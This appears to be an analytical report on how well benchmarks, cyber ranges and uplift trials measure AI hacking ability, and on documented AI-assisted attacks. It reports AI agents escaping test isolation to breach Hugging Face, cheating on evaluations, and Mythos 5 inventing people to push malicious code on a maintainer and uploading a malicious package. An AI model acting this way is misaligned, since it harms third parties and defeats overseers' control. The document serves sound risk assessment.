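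None of the four categories is hacking, and Epoch says the general index contains almost no cybersecurity benchmarks. The 0.68 therefore shows how closely scores in subjects such as maths and coding track each other, and hacking scores might track them more or less closely. Much of hacking is programming, so a reasonable guess for hacking and coding would be nearer 0.79.

### What release dates do to a correlation

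An invented example shows a more serious problem with the correlations. Two companies each release one model a year, and testers score every model on coding and on hacking.

| Year | Company A: coding | Company A: hacking | Company B: coding | Company B: hacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 20 | 14 | 24 | 10 |
| 2024 | 40 | 33 | 44 | 29 |
| 2025 | 60 | 52 | 64 | 48 |
| 2026 | 80 | 71 | 84 | 67 |

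Across all eight models, the rank correlation between coding and hacking scores is 0.90, but only because newer models score higher than older ones on both. Within each year, the model that scores higher on coding scores lower on hacking, so using coding scores to guess which of two models from the same year is the better hacker would give the wrong answer every time.

A trend over time doesn't have to be very strong to produce correlations like Epoch's. If two scores each have a correlation of 0.82 with release date and are otherwise unrelated, their correlation with each other will be about 0.67 (0.82 × 0.82), which is almost exactly Epoch's median for benchmarks from different categories.

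Epoch points out this problem. METR's time horizons cover models from 2019 to 2025, and models that far apart will rank in the same order on almost any test. Rankings can differ more when a benchmark covers only models released since December 2024. Epoch also warns that it had few models to work with. Some pairs of benchmarks may share as few as five, and two random rankings of five models would have a correlation of at least 0.7 about 12% of the time.

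Removing the whole effect of the date, though, could also remove some of the ability that coding and hacking share. Epoch notes that general capability correlates closely with the amount of computation used in training, which has also grown over time. If more computation makes a model better at both coding and hacking, the date partly stands in for that common cause.

How much this matters depends on what the scores are used for. A government planning for next year needs to know only that both scores will probably keep rising. A company that wants to tell from a new model's general scores whether it is dangerously good at hacking needs the two scores to be correlated among models built at about the same time.

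### Comparing models of the same date

The most direct test is to compare models released within a few months of each other and see whether those ahead in general ability are ahead in hacking by a similar amount. Large and small versions of one model would make an even better comparison, since their developer usually trains them at about the same time on similar data.

Open-weight models allow a rough version of this test, because the best of them trail the best closed models. AISI tried both kinds on 70 of its hacking tasks. The open model GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, released four months earlier, and DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, released five months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been 6 to 10 months, according to AISI's *Blog*. So a model's release date does not determine how well it hacks. To show that general ability does, researchers would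 need to find that the same models trail by about as many months on general tests. That comparison would be imperfect, because Epoch AI has some evidence that developers of open-weight models tune them more heavily for well-known benchmarks, which would inflate their general scores.

The two leading models of April 2026, GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview, scored 71.4% and 68.6% on AISI's expert-level hacking tasks, according to *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026), a paper on policy towards AI that can hack. AISI suggested at the time that hacking skill might be emerging as a by-product of general gains in autonomy, reasoning and coding. The similar scores from two rival companies fit that suggestion, but they could also mean that both companies had put similar effort into security training.

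Hacking scores followed general ability less closely in Anthropic's models from later in 2026. Mythos 5 was far better than Opus 5 at building Firefox exploits, despite similar scores on many general tests. Opus 4.7, whose hacking skill Anthropic had tried to hold back, was ahead of Opus 4.6 in general ability but not at exploiting browsers.

General improvement raises the average score, with smaller exceptions on individual tasks. In preliminary results, AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30% of tasks, depending on the set of tests.

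### Was Mythos Preview's jump general?

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) applied the method behind the general index to about fifteen hacking tests. The resulting index, the Cyber-ECI, had risen in a fairly straight line since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of that line (90% interval: 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (interval: 1 to 5 months). The intervals overlap, so the gap between the two models is uncertain, but both were almost certainly ahead of the trend.

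The near-tie on AISI's expert tasks seems to contradict this, but Epoch explains that there were two versions of Mythos Preview. Some testers had used an early version, which was very close to GPT-5.5. The version Anthropic gave its partners in April was much stronger. Models were also scoring near the maximum on several of the benchmarks in the first comparisons, so these could not have shown any large difference.

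Most of the fifteen tests measure how well a model builds exploits, and much of Mythos Preview's lead came from a few of them. One, ExploitGym, gives a model descriptions of 898 real flaws and asks it to use each one to take control of the program. Another, SCONE-Bench, consists of 405 smart contracts (programs that hold and move cryptocurrency) that thieves had attacked, and Mythos Preview exploited all of them. Epoch knew of no benchmark for finding flaws in source code that was still hard enough to measure further progress. It concluded that Mythos Preview was a large advance in building exploits, but that it was unclear how much it had improved at finding flaws, because earlier models were already very good at that.

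If the general index had also jumped by seven months, Mythos Preview was a much better model overall and its hacking improved to match. If the general index had stayed on its trend, something specific to hacking must have caused the jump. Epoch did not report which of these happened in its June analysis. Comparing how fast the two indexes rise over the years can't settle the question either, because Epoch scales the Cyber-ECI to rise at the same overall pace as the general index. This scaling does allow a comparison of one model's two scores. For example, a model with a Cyber-ECI of 160 and a general ECI of 155 would hack as well as expected of a model with a general ECI of 160. Epoch has since built the hacking index from 34 additional benchmarks, which should make such comparisons steadier.

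When AISI added Mythos Preview to the results of METR's software tests, the doubling time fell from 4.2 to 4.0 months. A new model shortens the doubling time only if it lies above the existing trend, so Mythos Preview was above the trend in software engineering too, and at least part of the jump was broader than hacking. The size of the change doesn't show whether the lead in software was as large as the lead in hacking, because one model among many can shift a fitted trend only slightly.

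The most likely explanation is that the model improved generally, with an additional gain on exploits. As with the gap between Opus 5 and Mythos 5, that additional gain need not come from security training. A model that became more reliable at long programming tasks would improve more on exploit tests than on an index that also includes maths and general reasoning, so software benchmarks are a better baseline for judging its hacking scores than the general index. If its hacking scores also rose much more than its software scores, security training would become a more likely explanation.

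### When the tests run out

Benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, according to Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*. Epoch AI judged that Mythos Preview had essentially saturated two of the best-known hacking benchmarks, Cybench and CyberGym. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes hacking challenges that technically trained people found very difficult in 2025, even with a chatbot's help and eight hours to work. People without security expertise can now solve all of them with AI agents.

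The highest achievable score on a benchmark can be well below 100% because some tasks are faulty, so raw scores can make models seem further from the limit than they are. Epoch found that about 5% of CyberGym's 1,507 tasks describe the flaw too vaguely, and it suspects that the true share is higher. The ExploitGym paper estimated that only 60 to 70% of its flaws can give an attacker control, so Epoch treats a score of 65% as full marks.

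Scores can also be too high. In July 2026, AISI reported on its blog that models had cheated in all of its tests of hacking ability. If a model gets an answer by cheating and the testers don't notice, its score rises even though its hacking skill hasn't improved.

Saturation also distorts correlations. When the best models all score between 95 and 100%, their order depends on a few tasks that are faulty or were solved by luck. Among the newest models, hacking scores would then seem unrelated to general ability, even if actual hacking skill rose perfectly in step with it. Older models' scores would still track general ability, so the overall correlation could stay high without showing whether the relationship holds for the newest models, which matter most.

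This makes the newest models hard to place on any of the trends. In June, Epoch described Mythos 5 as modestly better than Mythos Preview at hacking. AISI's horizon estimates from July were already longer than its longest task. Its evidence on the models of late 2026 comes from simulated networks instead. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on December 1, reports that both models solved its hardest simulation in every completed run, while an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never did. Shanklin's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra took five hours to solve a test that AISI had expected to hold "for a lot longer".

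Hacking ability was therefore still rising quickly at the end of 2026. It is harder to say whether it was rising faster than general ability, because a test that one model always fails and the next always passes shows which model is better but not by how much. To extend its horizons to these models, AISI would need many more long tasks, including some that GPT-6.2 Astra cannot finish.

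## Do test results carry over to real networks?

The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026 shows that AI agents can hack outside a simulation, at least against some targets. Nobody knows how often such attacks would work against a company that watches its network closely, because AISI's simulated networks have had no security staff and the real break-ins weren't designed to measure success rates.

### Two simulated networks

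AISI built two cyber ranges to test whether a model can combine its hacking skills in one long attack. The first, The Last Ones, is a 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines. It would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. The second, Cooling Tower, simulates an industrial control system.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* gives the first results for Mythos Preview, and Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives the first results for GPT-5.5. In May, AISI published new results, including some for the stronger version of Mythos Preview.

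| Model | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, early version | 3 of 10 attempts | None |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10 at first, 3 of 10 in May | None at first |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

With only ten attempts per model, two equally good models that each succeed 45% of the time would still differ by three or more successes in about a quarter of comparisons, so 6 successes against 3 is only weak evidence that Mythos Preview was better than GPT-5.5. Partial progress is more informative about the older models. The early version of Mythos Preview completed 22 of the 32 steps on average, and Opus 4.6, which never finished, completed 16.

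The early version failed on Cooling Tower because it got stuck in the part of the network made up of ordinary computers, so this doesn't show it was bad at attacking industrial equipment.

Failed attempts are also cheap. AISI allowed each attempt up to 100 million tokens, which cost roughly $85 with Opus 4.6. At that price, an attacker could afford many failed attempts, as long as nobody noticed them.

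### What the ranges leave out

On both ranges the model starts inside the network, so it doesn't have to break in. The ranges have no security staff looking for it and no software to detect or block intruders. The tests also don't penalize the model for actions that would set off an alarm. For these reasons AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access, and said it could not be sure about well-defended ones.

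Alarms could greatly reduce a model's success rate over a 32-step attack. Suppose a model completes the attack 60% of the time when nobody is watching. If each step has a 5% chance of setting off an alarm that makes someone throw the intruder out, the model gets through all 32 steps unnoticed only 19% of the time, and its overall success rate drops to about 12%. Retrying also becomes riskier, because each extra try gives someone another chance to notice, whereas a failed step on the range only uses up tokens. But a model that knew about the alarms might work more quietly, so we can't simply lower the test scores by a fixed factor.

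CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, had its own human experts attack two organisations that run critical infrastructure. According to eWeek's *CISA Red Team Tests Expose Cloud and Identity Gaps in Critical Infrastructure*, one organisation stopped the initial intrusion. CISA then continued the exercise as if the break-in had worked, and it took over the main network at both organisations. A test range that starts after the break-in would have left out the only defence that worked. But the exercise suggests that a network can be much weaker inside than at its edge, even when its owner has a competent security team.

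### A harder range

AISI has since built harder ranges in consultation with the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). On the hardest, Zero Energy, AISI strengthened the security controls and did not deliberately include a route for the attacker. This deals with one objection to The Last Ones, that a model might succeed only because the designers had built in a route for it to follow.

GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy in all 12 of its runs, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), and the fastest run cost an estimated $50 in computation. Although the sample is small, this is strong evidence of a high success rate, because a model with a true rate below 78% would solve all 12 less than 5% of the time.

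The result also has weaknesses. OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off, a set-up error gave the model a head start, and there was still no security team watching. Zero Energy therefore tests a model against stronger technical defences but not against people who respond to an intruder. The NCSC nonetheless argues in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that the progress of the leading models changes the risks for all organisations.

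Some of this ability is already available in a model that anyone can download. The open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro did about as well as Mythos 5 on three other new ranges with stronger security measures, according to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Neither model completed AISI's hardest range.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, has a live network and its own security team. In July, OpenAI agents broke into that network while taking ExploitGym, the exploit-building benchmark. Some of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and others on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. To measure the most the models could do, OpenAI (2026) had made them less likely to refuse and had run them without the classifiers that block dangerous hacking requests in its products. OpenAI relied on an isolated test environment to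 keep the agents off the internet.

The technical report that OpenAI published in August gives most of the dates.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| June 27 | A monitoring tool at OpenAI flags unusual activity by agents taking the test. Staff on call advise that there is no need to stop it. |
| July 5 | OpenAI discovers that agents have taken control of an internal software server, and shuts it down. |
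| July 7 | Testing resumes. |
| July 8 | Agents get around the controls and reach the internet. |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face and spread through its systems. |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing whose agents they were. |
| July 19–20 | Another alarm leads OpenAI to its own agents, and it informs Hugging Face. |

In under 13 hours, the agents went from running code in one small part of Hugging Face's systems to having administrator-level control in several groups of machines. They took private code and some internal data. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence that they tampered with public models or datasets.

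The agents cheated partly because some tasks were hard. Tasks that no model had ever solved made up 22% of ExploitGym but 93% of the tasks agents discussed on a message board they had improvised. Tuquero (2026) reports in *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans* that METR and Redwood Research, another independent research group, found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on the board and about 700 were involved in the attack.

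There is little doubt about the basic facts, because both companies investigated the attack, each from its own side. Hugging Face used an open-weight model to reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events. OpenAI then found stolen login details on its side, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them during its response. The security company CrowdStrike checked OpenAI's key findings.

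The break-in included much of what AISI's first two ranges leave out. The agents had to get into the network from outside, without a prearranged path. They used login details carelessly exposed online, but they also found zero-days without access to the source code. OpenAI concluded that the abilities AISI had measured "do apply in real-world settings".

That conclusion holds for the abilities themselves, but the attack took unusual resources. Hundreds of agents shared their discoveries, and OpenAI had given some of them far more computation than its customers can buy. The unreleased research model carried out most of the attack. A GPT-5.6 Sol agent repeated one of the break-ins, but Hugging Face's access controls then stopped it from going further. This fits the range results, in which GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy.

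The timeline also shows that real defenders, unlike ideal ones, don't always act promptly on alarms. OpenAI had an alarm two weeks before the break-in and let the test continue. At Hugging Face the agents spread over a weekend, and the company has since changed its system so that a serious alarm reaches someone within minutes on any day. In the invented example above, an alarm counted only if somebody acted on it. The organisation that failed to stop CISA's initial intrusion had also received alerts.

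### An attempted attack during an AISI test

AISI also had an incident that month. It was comparing two ranges by running seven models on them, for a total of 122 runs. It had deliberately given the agents internet access and, with the developers' agreement, switched off their cyber classifiers. On July 28 its security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine in an unusual way. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of the runs had acted against real people or organisations without being asked to. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and 2 by GPT-5.6 Sol.

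In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It invented several people and used them to press the maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm and contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. It then paused its riskiest hacking tests until it had tightened its controls on internet access and begun monitoring tests as they ran. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced on October 1 that most testing could resume.

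Mythos 5 went beyond its task in 9 of its 43 runs, but that rate is a poor guide to how often it would do so elsewhere. The runs were not independent, because later agents found and used accounts that earlier ones had left behind. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to believe that the task had no permitted solution. That mistake doesn't explain every case, since agents with correct instructions sometimes went beyond the task too.

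This incident is weaker evidence of hacking ability than the Hugging Face break-in because the serious attempts failed. It is better evidence about the ability to deceive people, which the first two ranges don't test. Mythos 5 could plan and carry out a deception over many steps, but one careful maintainer defeated it.

### Break-ins by simple means

A similar attack by the same model worked when it didn't have to convince a maintainer. During a test for Anthropic, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of software for the Python programming language. Fifteen systems installed it. Anthropic says the model then used login details leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database.

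This was one of four incidents in which Anthropic's models got into real systems during tests. The models were told they had no internet access, but the company that built the tests had left it open by mistake. Anthropic had turned off the models' cyber safeguards, as is usual in hacking tests. In another of the incidents, Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target.

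In the first three incidents that Anthropic disclosed, its models used basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Models from Google and Meta also reached real systems during security tests over the summer. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that in most of the summer's cases the models got in by basic means, such as using exposed login details.

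These cases fit AISI's conclusion from The Last Ones that a capable model can get through a weakly defended network. They provide little evidence about strong defences. The Hugging Face case offers the most support for the claim that models can get through those too, but the two companies involved describe the target differently. OpenAI writes of "hardened production environments", while Hugging Face says the agents got in through the systems that process other people's datasets, where AI platforms are especially exposed.

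### Would a criminal have got as far?

None of these incidents was misuse. A criminal might have done better than the agents did on their own, by choosing an easier target, giving clear instructions and helping when an agent got stuck. But a criminal would not have had OpenAI's research model or hundreds of agents running at OpenAI's expense.

The safeguards on commercial products might also have hindered the attack. After the incident, OpenAI gave its models the instructions and surrounding software from its coding product, Codex. In preliminary experiments, this could reduce the rate at which they attacked systems outside the test to less than 1% of what it had been. The result is encouraging about accidents, but it is weak evidence about crime, where someone would ask the model to attack, because the experiments measured only attacks that nobody had asked for.

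Classifiers matter more here because they can block a request even if the model would carry it out. OpenAI found that its production safeguards would have flagged the agents' work on ExploitGym as unsafe. Anthropic found that the classifiers on a later model, Claude Fable 5, would have blocked its three main incidents. Both companies tested their own products after the event, on material openly about hacking. Someone who disguised the purpose of a request would be harder to catch, and a criminal who ran an open-weight model would face no such filter.

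### The missing success rate

We would need to know about these agents' failures to work out how often they succeed. Break-ins get investigated, but an attempt that a good defence stops at once may leave little trace. OpenAI reports that its agents also made a variety of unsuccessful attempts. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found only its four incidents, but this doesn't give a success rate either, because many of the transcripts came from tasks unrelated to hacking. Calculating a useful rate would require a list of every real target that agents attacked and how well each was defended.

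CISA's exercise suggests one way to get such a figure. An organisation could let an AI agent attack its real network while its security staff worked as usual. Repeating this at many organisations would show how far alarms and human responses lower success rates from those measured on the ranges. AISI said in April that it would study AI-assisted penetration tests of real systems and build ranges with active monitoring and a live response to attacks.

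Even a low success rate would be useful to a criminal who didn't care which company was the victim. In the example with alarms, the model succeeded about 12% of the time. If it attacked 20 such networks and the outcomes were independent, it would have a 92% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attackers seem to be looking for easy openings. In November, the NCSC said that none of the weaknesses exploited in the recent AI-assisted attacks it had seen were new (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

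## How much does AI add to a human attacker's skill?

A person and an AI agent working together may break into networks that one or both of them could not break into alone. Studies so far disagree about whether beginners or experienced hackers gain more from AI help. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in the tasks and the kind of AI studied, since a chatbot that gives advice helps different people than an agent that does the work.

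### How researchers measure uplift

Suppose 200 beginners each get a day to break into a test copy of the shop program, and 100 of them, chosen at random, may use an AI model. If 30 people succeed with AI and 10 without it, the uplift is 20 percentage points. Random selection matters because people who choose to use AI may already be more skilled or more determined than people who don't. In a small study, most of the best hackers could still end up in one group by chance. Some researchers therefore pair people of similar experience and then give AI to one member of each pair at random.

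To find out who gains most from AI, researchers have to compare success rates with and without it at each level of skill. The answer can depend on whether they measure the gain in percentage points or relative to the starting rate. If AI raises beginners' success rate from 10% to 30% and experts' from 60% to 80%, both groups gain 20 points, but the beginners' rate triples while the experts' rises by a third.

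Measured uplift also depends on how difficult the task is. If nobody can finish a task even with AI, it will show no uplift, even if AI got everyone halfway. People who usually succeed without AI have little room to improve. Murray and colleagues gave already competent criminals a 60% chance of getting into a network without AI, and the experts they consulted saw this as a major limit on what AI could add.

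### RAND's trial

AISI commissioned RAND to measure how much AI helps less skilled attackers. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest et al., 2026) reports on the resulting randomised trial, which ran from September 2025 to January 2026. The 157 participants attempted three complete attack chains, which covered network operations, taking control of an operating system, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Only half of the participants could use AI, and they used it through chatbots. The models included OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

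Almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among participants with technical training. Novices who finished a challenge did so 2.2 times as fast with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times as fast. AI helped novices most with the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, by which they mean that AI gave people some basic skills, or the motivation to carry on, more than it improved their work at every stage.

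The differences were generally not statistically significant, so they could be due to chance. A rough calculation shows how large a gap chance alone can produce in a trial of this size. Suppose the 157 people had formed four equal groups of about 39 (novices and technical participants, each with and without AI), that 30% of people finish the easiest chain, and that AI makes no difference. A gap of 18 points or more between two of the groups would turn up about one time in ten. A difference of 13 points or more between how much AI appeared to help novices and how much it appeared to help technical participants would turn up more than a third of the time. The trial is therefore weak evidence, whether for the claim that novices gain more or for the claim that AI doesn't help.

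Another problem is that the speed figures include only people who finished. If AI helped some slower novices finish who would otherwise have given up, it made the AI group look slower than it would have with the same people in both groups. Refusals also slowed the AI group, half of whom had a model decline to answer at least once.

### The same challenges with an agent

By the time RAND published the trial, the chatbots used in it were out of date. In a follow-up, RAND gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running on Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. The agent solved each one in under an hour, and solving all of them cost less than $20 in total. The researchers' prompts contained no meaningful knowledge of hacking, and a person stepped in only when a process got stuck.

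The researchers ran the agent themselves and no novices took part, so this wasn't an uplift study. One model also saved time and money by using progress that a different model had left on a target. But the result changes what we should expect from a new trial. If an agent can complete an attack from a simple request, anyone who can install the agent can complete it too. The uplift is then the difference between a person's previous chance of success and certainty, which is largest for novices.

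Like AISI's first two ranges, the challenges had no defenders, and a novice may not know what to do when someone detects the attack.

### Studies of more experienced people

Basque, Doria and colleagues (2026), in *Decompiling the Synergy*, studied reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does without its original source code. They gave 24 novices and 24 experts two challenges each, with AI help on one of the two, chosen at random. AI raised the rate at which novices reached checkpoints in the challenges by about 98%, to the level of the experts, whose own rate hardly changed. Some experts did worse with AI because it reported vulnerabilities that did not exist.

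This is better evidence than RAND's that AI narrows the gap in skill, but only for one part of hacking. The AI could summarise code, rename its parts and suggest flaws, but it couldn't carry out an attack. The researchers also mainly recruited people who had already used language models for reverse engineering, so even the novices weren't complete beginners.

Experienced people gained much more when they had an agent. *Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorted 40 people with penetration testing experience into 20 matched pairs and gave one member of each pair Claude Code running on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Each participant had eight hours to attack an identical copy of a test network, and experts gave each proven weakness between 1 and 8 points for severity. The agent also attacked the network once by itself.

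| Result | People with AI | People without AI | Agent alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 66 | 27 | 76 |
| Average number of weaknesses proven | 15.3 | 5.6 | 22 |
| Proved a weakness on an internal machine | 13 of 20 | 3 of 20 | No |
| Attacked something outside the permitted area | 15 of 20 | 2 of 20 | Yes |

In 18 of the 20 pairs, the person with AI scored higher. Thirteen people with AI reached internal machines, compared with three without it. If AI made no difference, a gap at least that large would arise only about three times in 1,000. However, the highest individual score, 158, was achieved by someone working without AI.

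The agent alone scored more than the average person who had its help, yet it never got past the outer part of the network. It spent its time on a program where it kept finding weaknesses that led no further. One participant's agent stalled on the same program until the participant directed it to a different one, which led inside. Another participant's agent reported that it had run out of options, but it broke in after the participant told it to search more widely. A third participant accepted a similar report and stopped. These examples suggest that people added judgement about where to look next. The evidence is weak, though, because the agent ran alone only once, and even an agent that could get inside half the time would have a 50% chance of failing on a single run.

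The study can't show whether beginners would have gained as much, because 13 of the 20 people in each group had sustained or extensive experience and only one was at the lowest level.

A hacking competition called NeuroGrid, held in November 2025, compared teams at different skill levels. According to Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers*, the analysis covers 958 human-only teams and 120 teams using AI agents. IT Brief's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports that elite teams with AI completed up to 4.1 times as many tasks, while less skilled teams had weaker results. Abdullahi's *Hack the Box* concludes from the same competition that companies should give AI to people in the middle of the skill range. Teams registered as either human-only or AI-assisted, so the two groups may have differed from the start. Without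 random assignment, the competition is much weaker evidence than the trials, although its organiser, Hack The Box, calls it a controlled comparison.

Hacking experience may also be the wrong measure of skill. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) describes another competition, where people who knew little about hacking but a lot about AI achieved competitive scores, while people with moderate hacking experience who were new to AI solved few challenges.

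### Six hundred firewalls

Two criminal cases from 2026 show what people with limited skill did with AI outside research studies. AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) describes a Russian-speaking individual or small group, apparently motivated by money, who got into more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries between January 11 and February 18. A firewall controls the traffic between a company's network and the internet. The attacker got in through administrator login pages that the owners had left open to the internet with weak passwords and no second identity check, and did not exploit any vulnerabilities in the firewalls themselves.

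The attacker used at least two commercial AI services to plan attacks, write tools and sort the stolen data. Amazon's investigators thought that work on this scale would previously have needed a much larger and more skilled team. At several organisations the attacker took over the system that manages user accounts. But anything beyond the simplest methods of attack mostly failed. The attacker couldn't fix an exploit that didn't work or adapt when a network differed from the AI's plan, and moved on to easier targets when defences were good.

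Of the four factors in Murray and colleagues' formula, AI mainly increased the number of attempts. It did much less to raise the chance of success against a well-defended target.

Accounts of this case have tended to exaggerate it. Frank on Fraud's *Hacker With No Skills Used AI To Break Into 600 Companies* describes someone who didn't know how to launch an attack, but AWS rated the attacker's skill as low to medium and judged that the person could run standard hacking tools. Some organisations owned several of the firewalls, so the attacker broke into fewer than 600 companies.

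### Fourteen companies

The second attacker relied on agents. OALABS's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* analyses more than 1,000 sessions of Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which security researchers recovered from a server the attacker had broken into. The sessions include break-ins at 14 or more companies. According to Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026), the attacker often gave only vague instructions, and Claude then looked for weak points, wrote exploits, checked that it had got in and collected data.

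This is the clearest known case of an agent supplying skills that a criminal seemed to lack. The models involved were already at least a generation old when OALABS published its analysis. The firewall attacker struggled to make exploits work, while this attacker could leave that work to Claude. But the two attacked different targets, so the agent may not explain the whole difference.

The attacker probably wasn't a complete beginner. His files included several stolen copies of other people's Claude installations, which suggests that he routinely took over such installations. The logs contain no evidence that he made any money. He had Claude estimate what the stolen data was worth, but to profit from it he needed a buyer or a victim who would pay.

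Neither case has a control group, so nobody knows how many firewalls the first attacker would have reached with ordinary hacking tools, or whether the second would have broken into any companies without an agent.

### Why the known cases mislead

Investigators could study these two people in such detail only because both were careless. The first left plans, stolen passwords and victims' data on a server that anyone could open. The second kept his working files on somebody else's machine, and in one session asked Claude to edit a CV with his full name on it. Cisco Talos, the security research group of the network company Cisco, has studied a larger collection of criminals' AI logs, which the hackers had also exposed by accident, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026).

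If novices are more careless than skilled criminals, the known cases can overstate the share of AI-using criminals who are novices. Suppose 500 novices and 500 skilled criminals all use AI, and 5% of the novices and 0.5% of the skilled criminals leave their files exposed. Investigators will find about 25 novices and 2 or 3 skilled criminals. They might conclude that nine in ten criminals using AI are novices, when the true figure is half. The known cases may also miss the attackers who gain the most from AI, because a skilled attacker who runs an open-weight model on a private machine may leave no AI logs.

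As with the agents that attacked real networks during tests, most failures never become known. Suppose 400 novices try to break into companies with AI and 40 succeed. If investigators learn of one success in five but only one failure in a hundred, they will know of 8 successes and about 4 failures. The success rate will look like 67%, when it is really 10%. Even a reported failure can be easy to miss. The article by Frank on Fraud has only one line about an apparently unsuccessful attempt by the firewall attacker in December.

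Recovered files sometimes include the failures. One operator in the Cisco Talos collection had a list of 9,180 target machines and files that appeared to come from 54 of them, or about 0.6%. This rate gives context that a headline about 54 victims would lack, but many of the other machines may never have had the flaw the operator was trying to exploit.

### Do novices or mid-level groups gain most?

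The argument that AI helps novices more than experts is that it supplies skills novices lack and experts already have. The reverse-engineering study, RAND's uncertain estimates and the break-ins at the 14 companies support this. Anthropic's finding that attackers' skill only weakly predicts their risk score is also consistent with it.

CrowdStrike, by contrast, expects moderately resourced groups to benefit most, according to CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*. Examples include the ransomware gang Akira, which has attacked more than 250 organisations, and North Korea's state hackers. CSIS explains that such groups know enough to check a model's output but used to lack the people and time to work on a large scale. Less skilled criminals often can't recognise a model's mistakes. CSIS cites two ransomware programs with the same encryption faults, both traceable to templates from one criminal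 chatbot.

The logs studied by Cisco Talos support part of this argument. Novices built tools that partly worked but could not improve them much, while skilled attackers built highly effective ones. One person who knew bulk email well but was a weak programmer had AI build an entire mailing system. When a report showed that all 2,050 messages had arrived, which a novice might have believed, this person knew from experience that the number was implausible and told the AI to find the error.

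However, an agent that runs its own exploit can detect a failure without its user's help. CrowdStrike's view fits attacks that a model can only partly carry out, where a person has to choose a direction and combine the model's outputs, as in the experiment by Yu and colleagues. When an agent can complete an attack from a vague request, as Claude Code could with RAND's challenges, the user's skill matters much less and novices gain the most.

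Most likely, then, novices now gain most against weakly defended targets, and people with some skill gain most against harder ones. The boundary between those targets moves as models improve. None of these studies tested this directly, which would mean giving beginners and professionals the same recent agent and having both attack a defended network.

The attackers who gain the most skill from AI don't necessarily cause the most additional harm. Suppose AI gives a novice enough skill to go from no victims to 14, but makes a gang that already attacks 250 organisations only 20% more productive. The gang would add 50 victims, so it would take four such novices to add more. The novices would also still have to find a way to make money from their victims.

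## What do documented attacks show?

In summer 2025, a criminal used an AI agent for almost every task in a series of break-ins but still directed the work. By autumn 2026, criminals were leaving agents to attack a website for a day at a time, and Google had found a system that attacked without anyone approving its steps. Most of what we know about this change comes from AI developers and security companies, which have commercial reasons to publicise it.

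### Extortion with a coding agent

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a criminal who used Claude Code to steal data and then threatened to publish it unless the victims paid. The criminal targeted at least 17 organizations in one month, including government bodies, health-care providers, emergency services and religious institutions. Claude scanned the internet for ways in, helped during the break-ins, wrote malicious software and sorted the stolen files. It also studied victims' finances to work out how much to demand, and drafted the ransom notes. Most demands were between $75,000 and $500,000 in Bitcoin, and a few were higher.

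AI could have raised three of the four factors in Murray and colleagues' formula in this case: the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage per victim. As with the firewall attacker, there is no control group for measuring any increase.

Anthropic has described the criminal's role in two ways. According to OODA Loop, Jacob Klein, who leads the company's threat intelligence team, told The Verge that Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end". In November the company wrote that humans in this case had been "very much in the loop directing operations". Both descriptions can be true if Claude worked on every stage while the criminal decided what it should do next. The criminal gave Claude a file of preferred methods, though Claude could depart from it.

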